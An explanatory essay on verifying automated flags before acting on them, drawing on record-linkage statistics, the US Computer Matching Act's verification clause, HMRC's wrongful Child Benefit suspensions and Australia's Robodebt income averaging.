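# Independent verification before acting on another automated system's flag

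## Flags, matches and the arithmetic of false alarms

Computer matching means comparing two or more sets of records to find people whose entries disagree or overlap. US federal agencies have done it since at least the 1970s, according to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for the US Congress. Often one organisation's system compares the records and a different office acts on the result, by stopping a payment, raising a debt or cancelling a registration.

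*HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (The Detail, 2025) describes a Belfast woman, called Maria by reporters, who took a short holiday in Italy in May 2025. She flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, less than two hours away by bus across a land border with no passport checks. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, therefore had a record of her departure but not her return. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, stopped her payments and sent her a 12-page form asking for bank statements and letters from her son's school. HMRC's own payroll records would have shown that she had a full-time job in Northern Ireland. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that the first rollout of the scheme that flagged her saved £60 million,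 but also suspended payments without warning to over 8,000 people who were entitled to them.

A flag is an output of one system indicating that a person, record or event may meet some condition, such as fraud or, in Maria's case, non-residence. The upstream system produces the flag, and the downstream system, agent or office receives it and may act on it. An adverse action is a step that harms the person flagged, such as the suspension of Maria's payments. A pipeline is a chain of systems in which each one works from the output of the one before. It can have many more links than the two in Maria's case, and any of them may be an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, alone or with other agents, rather than only answering questions.

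A match is narrower than a flag: it is an agreement between an identifier in one record, such as a name or an address, and the same identifier in another. Ortiz notes that US congressional committees also called this a "hit" or a "raw hit". The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, which covers a large British matching exercise across councils, police, pension and health bodies, describes a match as a possible inconsistency that needs investigation. Under the notice, no one may assume fraud, error or any other explanation until the match has been investigated.

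### Joining two sets of records

Matching records would be easy if both sets contained a unique, error-free number for each person, but they rarely do. Harron (2022) writes in *Data linkage in medical research* that even identifiers such as the number the National Health Service (NHS) gives each patient nearly always have some errors or gaps, so people who link records rely on combinations of name, birth date, postcode and sex.

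One way to use such a combination is a fixed rule, which specialists call deterministic linkage. English hospital statistics treat two admissions as the same patient's if the records agree exactly on set combinations of NHS number, birth date, postcode and sex, tried in three steps. Such rules rarely join two people's records, because different people seldom share all the required details, but a single typing error can keep one person's records apart. In *Combining deterministic and probabilistic matching to reduce data linkage errors*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) reported 0.2% false matches and 4.1% missed matches for children's intensive care. The missed matches were unevenly spread and distorted readmission rates more for some groups, including ethnic minorities, than for others.

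The alternative, probabilistic linkage, scores each pair of records. Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017) explain in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* that every identifier that agrees adds to a match weight and every one that disagrees subtracts from it. Identifiers that distinguish people well count for more, so agreement on birth date adds much more than agreement on sex, which two strangers share about half the time. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a pair counts as the same person. Raising it reduces false matches but misses more true ones. In an example Harron gives, a threshold of 15 keeps false matches below 1% of the links but misses 40% of the true matches. Lowering it to −5 captures 90% of the true matches but gives a 30% false-match rate.

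The right threshold for a match depends on how the match will be used. Harron contrasts a system that guides drug administration, where linking the wrong patient's records could be dangerous, with one that sends invitations to health screening, where a few misdirected letters do no harm. A match that leads directly to an adverse action seems closer to the drug system.

### Four ways a match goes wrong

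The most obvious failure is flagging the wrong person. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, searched a national file of about 126 million vote records from the 2012 US presidential election for people who might have voted twice. About three million pairs of records shared a first name, a last name and a date of birth. The researchers estimated that 97% of these matching votes were cast by two different people. In a group of states that also shared the last four digits of voters' social security numbers, they could test the method more directly, and the share was 99.5%.

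A match can also identify the right person from a record that was once accurate but is no longer relevant. In 2025, HMRC questioned the residence of Mark Toal, a health worker in Belfast, because of a family holiday in 2022, and asked him for boarding passes he had long since thrown away. The Detail reports that he had lived at the same address for 23 years. Old records are weaker evidence about the present, and the people they concern have usually lost the papers that would explain them.

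Some fields measure something other than what their names suggest. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office's travel data derive mainly from details that carriers submit before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed the flight. Sharna Vincent, one of the parents in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but fell seriously ill and did not go. HMRC treated the booking as a journey and wrote to her two years later that she had left the country. In the vote records that Goel and colleagues used, an improbable 14% had a birthday on the first of the month, apparently because some election officials enter that date when they do not know the real one. Two different voters with the same name and the same placeholder birthday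 will therefore match perfectly.

In Maria's case, by contrast, every record was correct. She did leave on the day stated, and the Home Office had no record of her return. The mistake was to infer that she hadn't returned, which is fairly safe for a traveller who lives in Leeds but unsafe for one who can fly into Dublin Airport and cross an open border to get home. Indiana's election law relied on a similar inference. It required local registrars to cancel a registration if someone with the same name and birth date had registered more recently in another state, on the assumption that the older registration was out of date. Goel and colleagues examined roughly 26,000 pairs of registrations in which the social security digits indicated that both belonged to one person. Fewer than 10 of those pairs had produced two votes. In more than 2,500, the voter had used only the older registration, which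 Indiana's rule would have cancelled. The policy would have removed about 300 registrations used to cast seemingly legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented, and identifying people more accurately would not have helped.

### Precision and the base rate

How often, then, is a flag right? The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and it depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all records checked for which the suspected condition is true. Let s be the share of true cases that the system flags, and f the share of innocent records that it flags by mistake. Out of all the records, a fraction bs are true cases with a flag, and a fraction (1 − b)f are innocent records with a flag. Precision is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

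precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose an agency checks the records of one million people, 1% of whom are ineligible, and the system flags 90% of the ineligible people and 1% of the eligible ones. The system correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 ineligible people and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 eligible people. The agency therefore receives 18,900 flags, of which about 48% are right.

Yet the same system is right on about 99% of the records, because it also correctly passes over 980,100 eligible people. That figure is accurate but nearly useless to someone deciding whether to act on a flag, and a system that flagged nobody would score slightly higher on it. Harron makes the general point that in linkage, where non-matches far outnumber matches, precision is more informative than the share of non-matches that a system handles correctly.

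Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter.

| Base rate (b) | True cases flagged (s) | Innocent records flagged (f) | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

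Catching every true case barely raises precision, while cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth of its value nearly doubles it. A change in the base rate, which the system's designers do not control, can lower the same software's precision from 91% to 8%. A pilot on a high-risk group may therefore look excellent but give an agency little idea of what will happen when it runs the match on everyone.

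The double-voting search is an extreme example. A file of 126 million records contains about eight quadrillion possible pairs, so three million coincidental matches amount to roughly one pair in 2.7 billion. That false-match rate is low by almost any engineering standard, but one person voting twice is rarer still, so nearly all the matches were false.

Matching is still useful. In the worked example, nearly half of the flagged people are ineligible, compared with one in a hundred among records picked at random. Agencies keep using matching because it saves investigators so much effort. The problem arises when an office assumes that everyone flagged is ineligible, instead of using the flags to decide whom to check.

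The formula is also hard to apply because an agency seldom knows f. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) observes that linkage errors mostly cannot be measured from within, since anyone who knew which links were wrong would have corrected them. Estimating them requires outside evidence.

### What counts as independent verification

Independent verification means confirming the specific fact behind a flag from evidence that does not share the flag's likely source of error. The value of such a check is easiest to see if the formula is written as odds. The odds that a flag is right are

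b/(1 − b) × s/f

which in the worked example is 1/99 × 90, or ten right flags for every eleven wrong ones. Now add a second source that supports the flag in 90% of the true cases and, mistakenly, in 10% of the innocent ones. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the first system's, it multiplies the odds by a further nine. Of the 18,900 flags, 8,100 true ones and 990 false ones survive, and precision rises from 48% to 89%. The check has a cost besides its price, since it drops 900 true cases.

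A second check helps only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running the same match again returns the same 18,900 names, including the wrong ones, and leaves the odds unchanged. HMRC could have asked the Home Office about Maria repeatedly and received the same accurate but misleading answer each time. A payroll entry or a school register could have settled her case, because neither depends on how she crossed a border. The right source depends on the suspected error. Another identifier can show that the match found the wrong person, and a current record can show that the data is out of date. If the inference itself is at fault, the check has to test the conclusion, in this case whether Maria lives in the UK, rather than the data behind it.

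Even a good source may confirm a fact but be unable to rule it out. A recent UK payslip is strong evidence that a parent still lives in the country, but the lack of one proves little. Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer whose payments HMRC stopped over a work trip she never took, told The Detail that payroll records do not exist for people like her.

A human signature adds nothing by itself, because an official who sees only the flag cannot tell the 9,000 from the 9,900, however conscientious they are. An office can involve a human without checking the information. The US House committee whose 1990 report Ortiz quotes asked for both human involvement and reasonable steps to determine that the information was accurate, complete and timely.

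Asking the person is better if they answer, because a payslip or school letter sent in reply is new evidence. Silence is much harder to interpret. People who have moved away may never see the letter, but people who have not moved may be ill, be put off by a long form, or mistake the letter for junk mail. Morse, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors*, studied registered voters in Wisconsin whom officials had identified as likely to have moved and who had not answered a postcard about it. At least 4% of them later voted at the address officials thought they had left, and minority registrants were twice as likely as white ones to do so. The share who had not moved must be higher, since some people who stay at the same address do not vote.

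Counting non-responses as confirmed cases can also make a check look more accurate than it is. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC assessed 61% of the enquiries in its 2024 pilot as ineligible claims, which is a good rate for a fraud check. But HMRC also ended payments to parents who did not respond, so some of that 61% may be unanswered letters rather than confirmed absences. A flag therefore needs to be passed on with its verification status, meaning whether anyone has checked it, how, and against what.

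An AI agent that takes flags from another system can act on thousands of them in minutes, well before the first wrongly flagged person gets through to a helpline. The agent can also look up a second record with very little effort, so the effort of checking is a weaker reason to skip it than when every check took up an official's time.

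## US computer matching and the 1988 rule that matches be verified

In 1977 Joseph Califano, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, announced Project Match, a computer search for federal employees who were receiving welfare they weren't entitled to. His department compared government payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the country's main cash benefit for poor families with children. This was the first major federal match. Eleven years later, Congress wrote a general rule about checking the results of such searches before acting on them.

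In *Project Match*, a Civil Service Commission memo to federal personnel directors, Jacobson (1977) reported over 1,700 "raw matches" in the first count for Washington, D.C. The subject line described the people sought as "illegally receiving" AFDC, but Jacobson wrote in the text that someone had to review every name before anybody revealed it or took any action, and that many of the people would prove to be entitled to their benefits. The attached form had spaces for salary, work schedule (full-time, part-time or intermittent) and the dates on which the person had joined and left the payroll. A person could legitimately appear on both the payroll and AFDC lists, since a part-time clerk might earn little enough to qualify, or might have left the government before claiming.

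Clarke (1995), in *Computer Matching by Government Agencies*, traced what became of the national results.

| Stage of Project Match | Number | Share of raw hits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 33,000 | 100% |
| Left after filtering | 7,100 | 22% |
| Cases investigated internally | 638 | 1.9% |
| Prosecutions | 55 | 0.17% |
| Convictions | about 35 | 0.1% |

The convictions were all for minor offences. Nobody went to prison, and the fines totalled less than $10,000. But the bottom row is a poor guide to the precision of the match, because an agency can overpay someone through its own mistake and prosecutors don't pursue small cases. According to *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the project also generated more information than officials could follow up, so the 7,100 were only "possibly" ineligible.

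Time magazine reported that a pilot match covering the department's 6,000 Washington employees had produced 216 raw hits. Of the people flagged, 77 were wholly ineligible for welfare and 39 were getting too much. Together they made up 54% of the hits but about 2% of the workforce, so a hit was a very good reason to look at someone's case. Stopping payments altogether would have been right for about a third of those flagged, the ones who were wholly ineligible.

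Some government lawyers had doubted that the match should happen. The Privacy Act of 1974 barred agencies from using personal information for a new purpose without consent, except for a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that personnel records were not collected to catch welfare abuse and that there was not yet any probability of wrongdoing by any particular employee, but the commission released its tapes anyway.

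### The Massachusetts bank match

States adopted computer matching quickly, partly because Congress required them, starting in 1979, to match AFDC recipients against wage records. In 1982 Massachusetts also compared its welfare rolls with bank accounts.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Check of welfare clients shows hidden bank funds* (1982) reported the first results. A check of 63 banks had turned up $25 million in undisclosed assets. One recipient had more than $200,000, and 280 people had at least $20,000 each. Governor Edward King said that recipients nationwide might be hiding as much as $16 billion. Welfare rules limited recipients' savings, so if those accounts really belonged to the people on the rolls, the state was paying many people who were not eligible.

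According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the match identified about 600 people with accounts above the limit, and about 160 of them received notices ending their benefits. More than 110 of those notices, over two-thirds, turned out to be based on wrong information. The error rate among all 600 hits may have been different.

Some of the errors came from inaccurate Social Security numbers. In other cases the account was real, but it held money in trust for burial expenses. The burial accounts are more instructive, because the bank's figure was correct and checking the same record again would only have confirmed it. An official had to find out whether the recipient could spend the money, which the balance didn't show.

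Massachusetts had been warned in 1979, when Judge Garrity of the federal district court there granted a temporary restraining order in *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King* to recipients challenging a fraud investigation that the state had begun on the basis of a computer match.

### Kusserow against Shattuck

By 1984 computer matching was contentious enough for the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* to print an exchange under the heading "Should It Be Banned?" In *Computer Matching* (Dallaire, Shattuck and Kusserow, 1984), Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, debated John Shattuck, who had testified about matching for the American Civil Liberties Union.

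Kusserow defended matching as a way to root out waste and fraud. A year earlier he had reported that one project, which compared social security payments with Medicare's records of deaths, had recovered about $7.5 million and was expected to save $25.2 million over time. *Computer Matching To Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs* (1982), from Congress's auditors at GAO, also described matching as a systematic and efficient way to screen records for possible erroneous payments. David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, whose 1985 study the Office of Technology Assessment summarises, examined wage matching in four places and found benefits of between $1.19 and $2.67 for every dollar of cost. They had chosen programmes that ran well, with timely data and enough staff to follow up the hits, and they warned that matching might be ineffective elsewhere.

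Following up the hits was also the expensive part of matching, and draft figures from a presidential council on government efficiency show that the cost varied widely. In a match between the tax service and the Labor Department, staff spent about $1 million on verification and identified $103,000 in overpayments. A match between the federal personnel office and the Social Security Administration needed about $94,000 of verification and identified $9.1 million. If every hit has to be checked, checking will cost more than the errors are worth for some matches, and it may be sensible not to run those.

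Kusserow wrote that for a large match, officials need to analyse only a sample of the hits to verify the matching process. He said they should then take corrective measures, "proceeding cautiously against any individual where doubt exists".

Checking a sample helps an agency decide whether to trust a match at all. If Massachusetts had investigated a random 20 of its 160 cases before sending any notices, it could have expected about 14 to be wrong, and presumably someone would have stopped the process. But a sample only estimates the share of hits that are correct. It doesn't show whether a particular recipient's account is a burial trust. Being careful only with doubtful cases doesn't solve this either, because a false hit usually looks just like a true one until somebody investigates it.

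Shattuck called computer matching a threat to individual rights. The American Civil Liberties Union and other critics had attacked Project Match as a "fishing expedition", and the Office of Technology Assessment later set out the constitutional argument behind this criticism. The state is supposed to have some reason to suspect a person before it searches their papers, but a match searches everyone's records to find suspects. The people it flags may then have to prove their innocence.

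This argument was unlikely to succeed in court. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that a bank's records of its customers are the bank's property, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the same logic might apply to government files. The Office also noted that judges generally put the public interest in detecting fraud ahead of a recipient's privacy.

Verifying hits partly reconciles the two positions. It does nothing for someone who objects to the search itself, since innocent people's records are still searched. But it protects those people from losing their benefits by mistake, and it preserves most of the savings, which come from correct hits. Congress eventually let the searches continue with new paperwork requirements, and put its strictest condition on taking adverse action based on a hit.

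### What agencies knew about their own hits

The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed federal agencies for its 1986 study and found that the number of matches had nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Agencies reported 110 matching programmes, but they could give the number of records, the number of hits and the share of hits verified as accurate for only 20% of the matches. In those matches, the verified share ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

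| Match | Records | Hits | Verified as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department staff drawing unemployment benefit | 22,000 | 98 | about 10% |
| Federal employees and pensioners wrongly receiving veterans' compensation | about 15 million | 5,166 | about 23% |
| Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | about 10 million | 46,860 | 100%, according to officials |

The student-loan figure may be less odd than it looks, because that match was meant to find people with a government job and an overdue loan, and the two files recorded exactly those facts. The veterans' match required a further inference, that someone receiving compensation was receiving it wrongly.

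Of 37 agency units that took part in matching, only three did a cost-benefit analysis beforehand and only four did one afterwards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which was supposed to oversee matching, had issued guidelines in 1979 and loosened them in 1982, but had never disapproved a match.

Congress had already tried a remedy on a smaller scale. The Deficit Reduction Act of 1984 ordered states to check the incomes of people on AFDC, Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment compensation against other agencies' records. It also barred agencies from cutting anyone's benefits until they had taken appropriate steps to verify the information independently, told the person what they had found and given them a chance to contest it.

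### The verification clause

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 extended this approach to federal benefit programmes generally. It did so by amending the Privacy Act, and the central passage is 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), which appears in the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1974). Before an agency may suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a benefit because of a match, or take other adverse action, it has to do the following:

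1. **Verify.** The agency must investigate and confirm the specific information on which it means to act. Where money is involved, it must confirm the amount of the asset or income, whether the person actually has or had access to it for their own use, and when they had it.
2. **Notify.** It must send the person a statement of its findings and tell them that they can contest these.
3. **Wait.** It must let the programme's own response period run out or, if the programme has none, allow 30 days from the day it posts the notice.

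The notice must contain findings, so the agency has to investigate before sending it. If the person doesn't reply, the agency can act on a fact it has already confirmed, whereas HMRC ended Child Benefit solely because a parent had not replied.

An agency may act early if waiting could threaten public health or safety. It may also skip verification if its Data Integrity Board approves, but it must still give notice and wait. The board can waive verification only if the information is limited to the identity of recipients and the amount of federal benefit that the source agency itself pays them, and if there is "a high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. Every agency that takes part in matching must have such a board, made up of its own senior officials. The agency's inspector general, if it has one, must be a member but may not be chairman.

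The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), a page of staff instructions still in the agency's online manual in October 2026, describes how this exception works for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money. Three outside sources qualify: the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the federal personnel office. Unless the data needs further work, the computer records the other agency's figure, generates the notice and adjusts the benefit automatically.

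So the Act allows one automated system to act on another's output without a check of the individual case. This is reasonable because the agency that pays a pension is the best authority on how much it pays. But a pension attached to the wrong person's record could still go undetected, and that person's remaining protection is the notice.

### One bank balance, from hit to decision

Suppose that a match covered by the Act links an account containing $6,000 to the social security number of a woman whose benefit has a savings limit of $2,000. (The figures are invented.)

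The benefit office should first find out whose account it is, for instance by asking the bank for the holder's name, address and date of birth. If someone mistyped a digit and the account belongs to a stranger, the case ends. The clause doesn't mention identity separately, but an office can hardly confirm information about a person without knowing that it has the right person.

Suppose the account is hers and a bank statement confirms the $6,000. Massachusetts could have confirmed this much about its burial accounts. The office then asks whether she can use the money and learns that $4,500 of it is in a burial trust she cannot draw on. That leaves $1,500 for her own use, which is under the limit, so the office has no grounds for changing her benefit even though the hit was accurate.

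If there is no trust and all the money is hers, her eligibility depends on when she had it. Her statements might show that the balance rose above $2,000 in March and fell back below it in June. In that case, she may have to repay some benefits from the spring, but she is eligible now, and ending her current payments would be a mistake.

The office has grounds to end the benefit only if she can spend the money and still has it. The Data Integrity Board cannot shorten the inquiry, however reliable the bank's records are, because a bank balance is not a benefit that the source agency pays. The office then writes to her with its findings. If the programme sets no response period and the office posts the letter on 1 June, it must keep paying her until the end of the month, even if its findings are right.

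The letter also has to be clear enough to answer, because a recipient who doesn't know what the state thinks it has found can't produce evidence against it. In *Febus v. Gallant* (1994), Judge Ponsor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts held that termination notices sent to recipients after a computer search of neighbouring states' welfare rolls were unlawfully vague, and granted a preliminary injunction.

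### Matches outside the rule

The Act covers only computerised comparisons that use at least one federal system of records. The comparison must also check people's eligibility for federal benefit programmes or their compliance with the rules, help recover payments or debts under those programmes, or compare federal personnel or payroll records. The Massachusetts bank match would apparently have fallen outside the Act, because it compared a state's welfare rolls with private banks' files. Checking voter rolls against citizenship data, a subject of litigation in 2026, does not on its face concern benefits or payroll. The Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

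Several kinds of match are exempt even when they use federal records, including statistical work, various tax matches, background checks for security clearances, and searches for evidence against a named person once a criminal or civil investigation has begun. Ortiz also lists work by inspectors general on fraud, waste and abuse as exempt, and notes that the Act doesn't apply to federal matches involving non-government parties and data.

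The 1988 rule has a gap for matches that use only one agency's records. These are exempt unless their purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel, so federal employees have a protection that benefit recipients lack. The Social Security Administration therefore exempts comparisons with its own earnings and beneficiary files from independent verification. Those files may be better than most, but an entry that is old or under the wrong number does the same harm whichever agency keeps it.

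People the Act doesn't cover still have some protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before the government ends their benefits. Because recipients have to take part in a hearing, it helps those who are ill or confused by the notice less than verification would.

### Enforcement by boards and auditors

On paper, the Act also bars an agency from handing over records for matching if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency isn't verifying hits or giving notice. Each match needs a written agreement that sets out how verification will work and estimates the savings. The Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement and normally has to see a cost-benefit analysis first. An agreement can run for up to 18 months.

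GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) examined how the new process had worked after five years. The auditors identified 71 matching programmes at 14 agencies, covered by 447 agreements, and reviewed 277 of those agreements in depth. They found that the process had not led the boards to cancel or refuse any matches. They also found that agencies were not giving proposals full and earnest reviews, and found no evidence that privacy requirements affected approval. Clarke judged cost-benefit analysis ineffective as a control on matching in both the United States and Australia.

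GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) called on OMB and the agencies it had examined to ensure consistent implementation of the Act. Agencies still disagreed about which matches the Act covered, and Ortiz reports that the auditors attributed this partly to unclear guidance from OMB.

These findings mostly concern agreements, boards and guidance. A verification procedure in a signed agreement is weak evidence that caseworkers followed it, for example by calling the bank. Only an audit of individual cases can show whether they did. If an agency cuts someone's benefit without checking, that person can sue, but can win damages only by showing that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

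Other critics think the Act already demands too much. An opinion article in The Hill calls it overly broad and argues that it stops the government from monitoring payments as a bank or card company does. The article blames a lack of effective technology for an estimated $135 billion in overpayments in 2024. The article has a point about speed, because a new matching agreement cannot take effect until 30 days after the agency sends a copy to Congress, a wait that card companies don't face.

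But that delay comes before the match, so lawmakers can shorten it and still require agencies to check each hit. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 does roughly this. For matches in the government's central payment-screening system, it allows waivers of subsection (o), which requires the written agreements, but not of the verification clause in subsection (p). An executive order of March 2025 on "information silos" told agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, to the extent the law allows. Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, an agency that gets its data faster must still verify a covered match before it cuts a benefit.

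The clause also gives agencies more room to withhold money than its critics tend to acknowledge. For new applications it bars only a "final denial", so an agency can apparently keep an application open while it checks a match. The restriction mainly affects benefits already being paid, which the person may be living on.

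## Robodebt: averaged tax data treated as proof of debt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to reclaim money from people who had drawn welfare benefits. The scheme had several official names, including Online Compliance Intervention, but Australians know it as Robodebt. Its software compared the pay employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If nobody explained a difference, the software calculated a debt as if the pay had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report, put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people.

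A clause in a 1988 US law requires an agency to confirm when a person had income before acting on it. Under Robodebt, the Australian government instead guessed the timing by averaging tax data.

### From a tax record to a debt

Recipients of Australian benefits declare their earnings every fortnight, and Centrelink reduces that fortnight's payment if the earnings pass a threshold. Employers report total earnings to the tax office for a period that may be the whole financial year, from July to June.

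Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of the process by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, obtained the employers' totals and compared them with people's declarations. For the first three financial years covered, starting in July 2010, the comparison flagged 866,857 possible overpayments. The department then told each person to go online and explain the discrepancy.

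If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or could not explain the difference, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit. The department could add a 10% penalty. To collect the money, it cut people's current benefits, seized their tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

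### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses her job and receives benefits for the next 13 fortnights, until the end of June, with no other income. She correctly declares zero earnings while on benefits, and her employer correctly reports that she earned A$26,000 for the financial year. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight.

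| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Declared to Centrelink | not on benefit | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | none | A$1,000 |

Under invented rules, simpler than the real ones, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$450, so the false overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to A$5,850. A 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

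A payslip or the date she left her job would have shown that she owed nothing. If her employer had entered the dates she actually worked, the software would have spread her earnings over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers could enter the full financial year instead, so the dates in a tax record, like the placeholder birthdays in American vote files, might not be real.

Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Under the invented rules, someone on benefit who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit in the first. Averaging assigns A$100 to each fortnight, which triggers no reduction. Because the errors run in both directions, the department couldn't have fixed the method by reducing every debt by a fixed percentage.

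The same error happened to Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed Austudy, a student benefit, for the second half. The Canberra Times reported that Centrelink had averaged her income across all 26 fortnights.

Her pattern of work was ordinary. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. The share was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for Austudy and Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. During 2015–16, about 500,000 people joined Newstart and 325,000 left. The calculation assumed a stable income,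 which was wrong for at least nine in ten recipients with earnings. Michigan's unemployment agency spread claimants' income in a similar way.

### What the software replaced

According to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), the department had been comparing its records with employer-reported pay since 2004, and computers had long done the comparing. The scheme changed the work that followed a flag.

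| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the likelihood of overpayment and the size of the discrepancy | A planned 783,000 reviews a year |
| First response to a flag | An officer read the file and contacted the person | The system sent a letter |
| Getting details from employers | The department could require them | The recipient had to ask for them |
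| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the department had no other information it accepted |
| Years covered | One at a time | Several at once, going back about five years |

Robodebt automated the letter, the calculation and the demand, but dropped the officer's inquiry, including the request to the employer. A deputy secretary told a Senate committee that the department was trying to eliminate the need for staff to make such requests.

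The earlier results should have made officials cautious. Clarke and his co-authors cite evidence to the same committee suggesting that only about a quarter of the people reviewed under the old system owed anything. If so, even the most promising flags had a precision of about 25%, and staff were dismissing the false ones before anyone received a demand. A programme that processed hundreds of thousands of weaker flags would probably have even lower precision.

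Recipients had to establish when they had earned the money, although they lacked the department's legal powers to get payroll details from employers. Some employers had gone out of business. At the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months, but according to Clarke and colleagues, the demands could go back more than seven years. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

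Only about 40% of people responded in the 2015 pilots, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. Former recipients had often moved house or stopped checking their online government account, so not responding was no evidence of when they had worked.

Even people who replied could be given a false debt. Some logged on, saw their employer's name and a correct total for the year, and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the department's software would then treat the total as steady fortnightly income, although they had confirmed only the amount and not when they earned it.

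### The government's case for the scheme

The government had reason to look for welfare overpayments. Official estimates put them at between A$1.5 billion and A$4 billion a year, out of about A$160 billion in payments, although other estimates were less than a tenth of that. People with irregular shifts could easily declare the wrong amount, and a few cheated. The 866,857 flags came from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, and staff reviewed 20,000 a year, roughly one in fourteen. Officials could reasonably suspect that some of the unreviewed files involved debts.

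In the May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Later forecasts were larger. Clarke and his co-authors give A$3.7 billion over four years from 2016–17, and Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes a goal of A$4.77 billion from debt recovery and reduced public service costs.

These forecasts relied heavily on flags that nobody had reviewed. The Royal Commission's overview points out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money for each year. In the worked example, anyone who works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half produces a large discrepancy even if they report their income honestly.

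The scheme looked successful for a while because the department counted its own calculations as results. In January 2017 the government credited it with identifying close to A$300 million in overpayments after 169,000 notices. Averaging had generated many of those debts, and the total would have been the same even if all of them had been wrong.

By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online scheme. Officials' main defence was that they used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to supply better information. That defence is inadequate because most people had not supplied that information.

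### Warnings from lawyers and tribunals

Officials raised legal objections to income averaging before Robodebt began. The Social Security Act 1991 set benefits by a person's actual fortnightly income. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, David Mason, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote in November 2014 that averaging income over an extended period "does not accord with legislation". The department's in-house lawyers raised a similar concern at about the same time. A February 2015 briefing for ministers noted that the plan would need a change in the law.

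The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the government assessed income would not change. Ministers approved it as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

From September 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 notifications a week, and by the new year the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry and reported in April 2017 that the online system had many technical faults but raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

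The Ombudsman's approval was a poor independent check because it depended on the departments he was supposed to be checking. His report relied partly on a new opinion from an in-house lawyer at Social Services, which cited no statute or case for its view that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Officials also gave him a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and Human Services employees had a good deal of input into the report.

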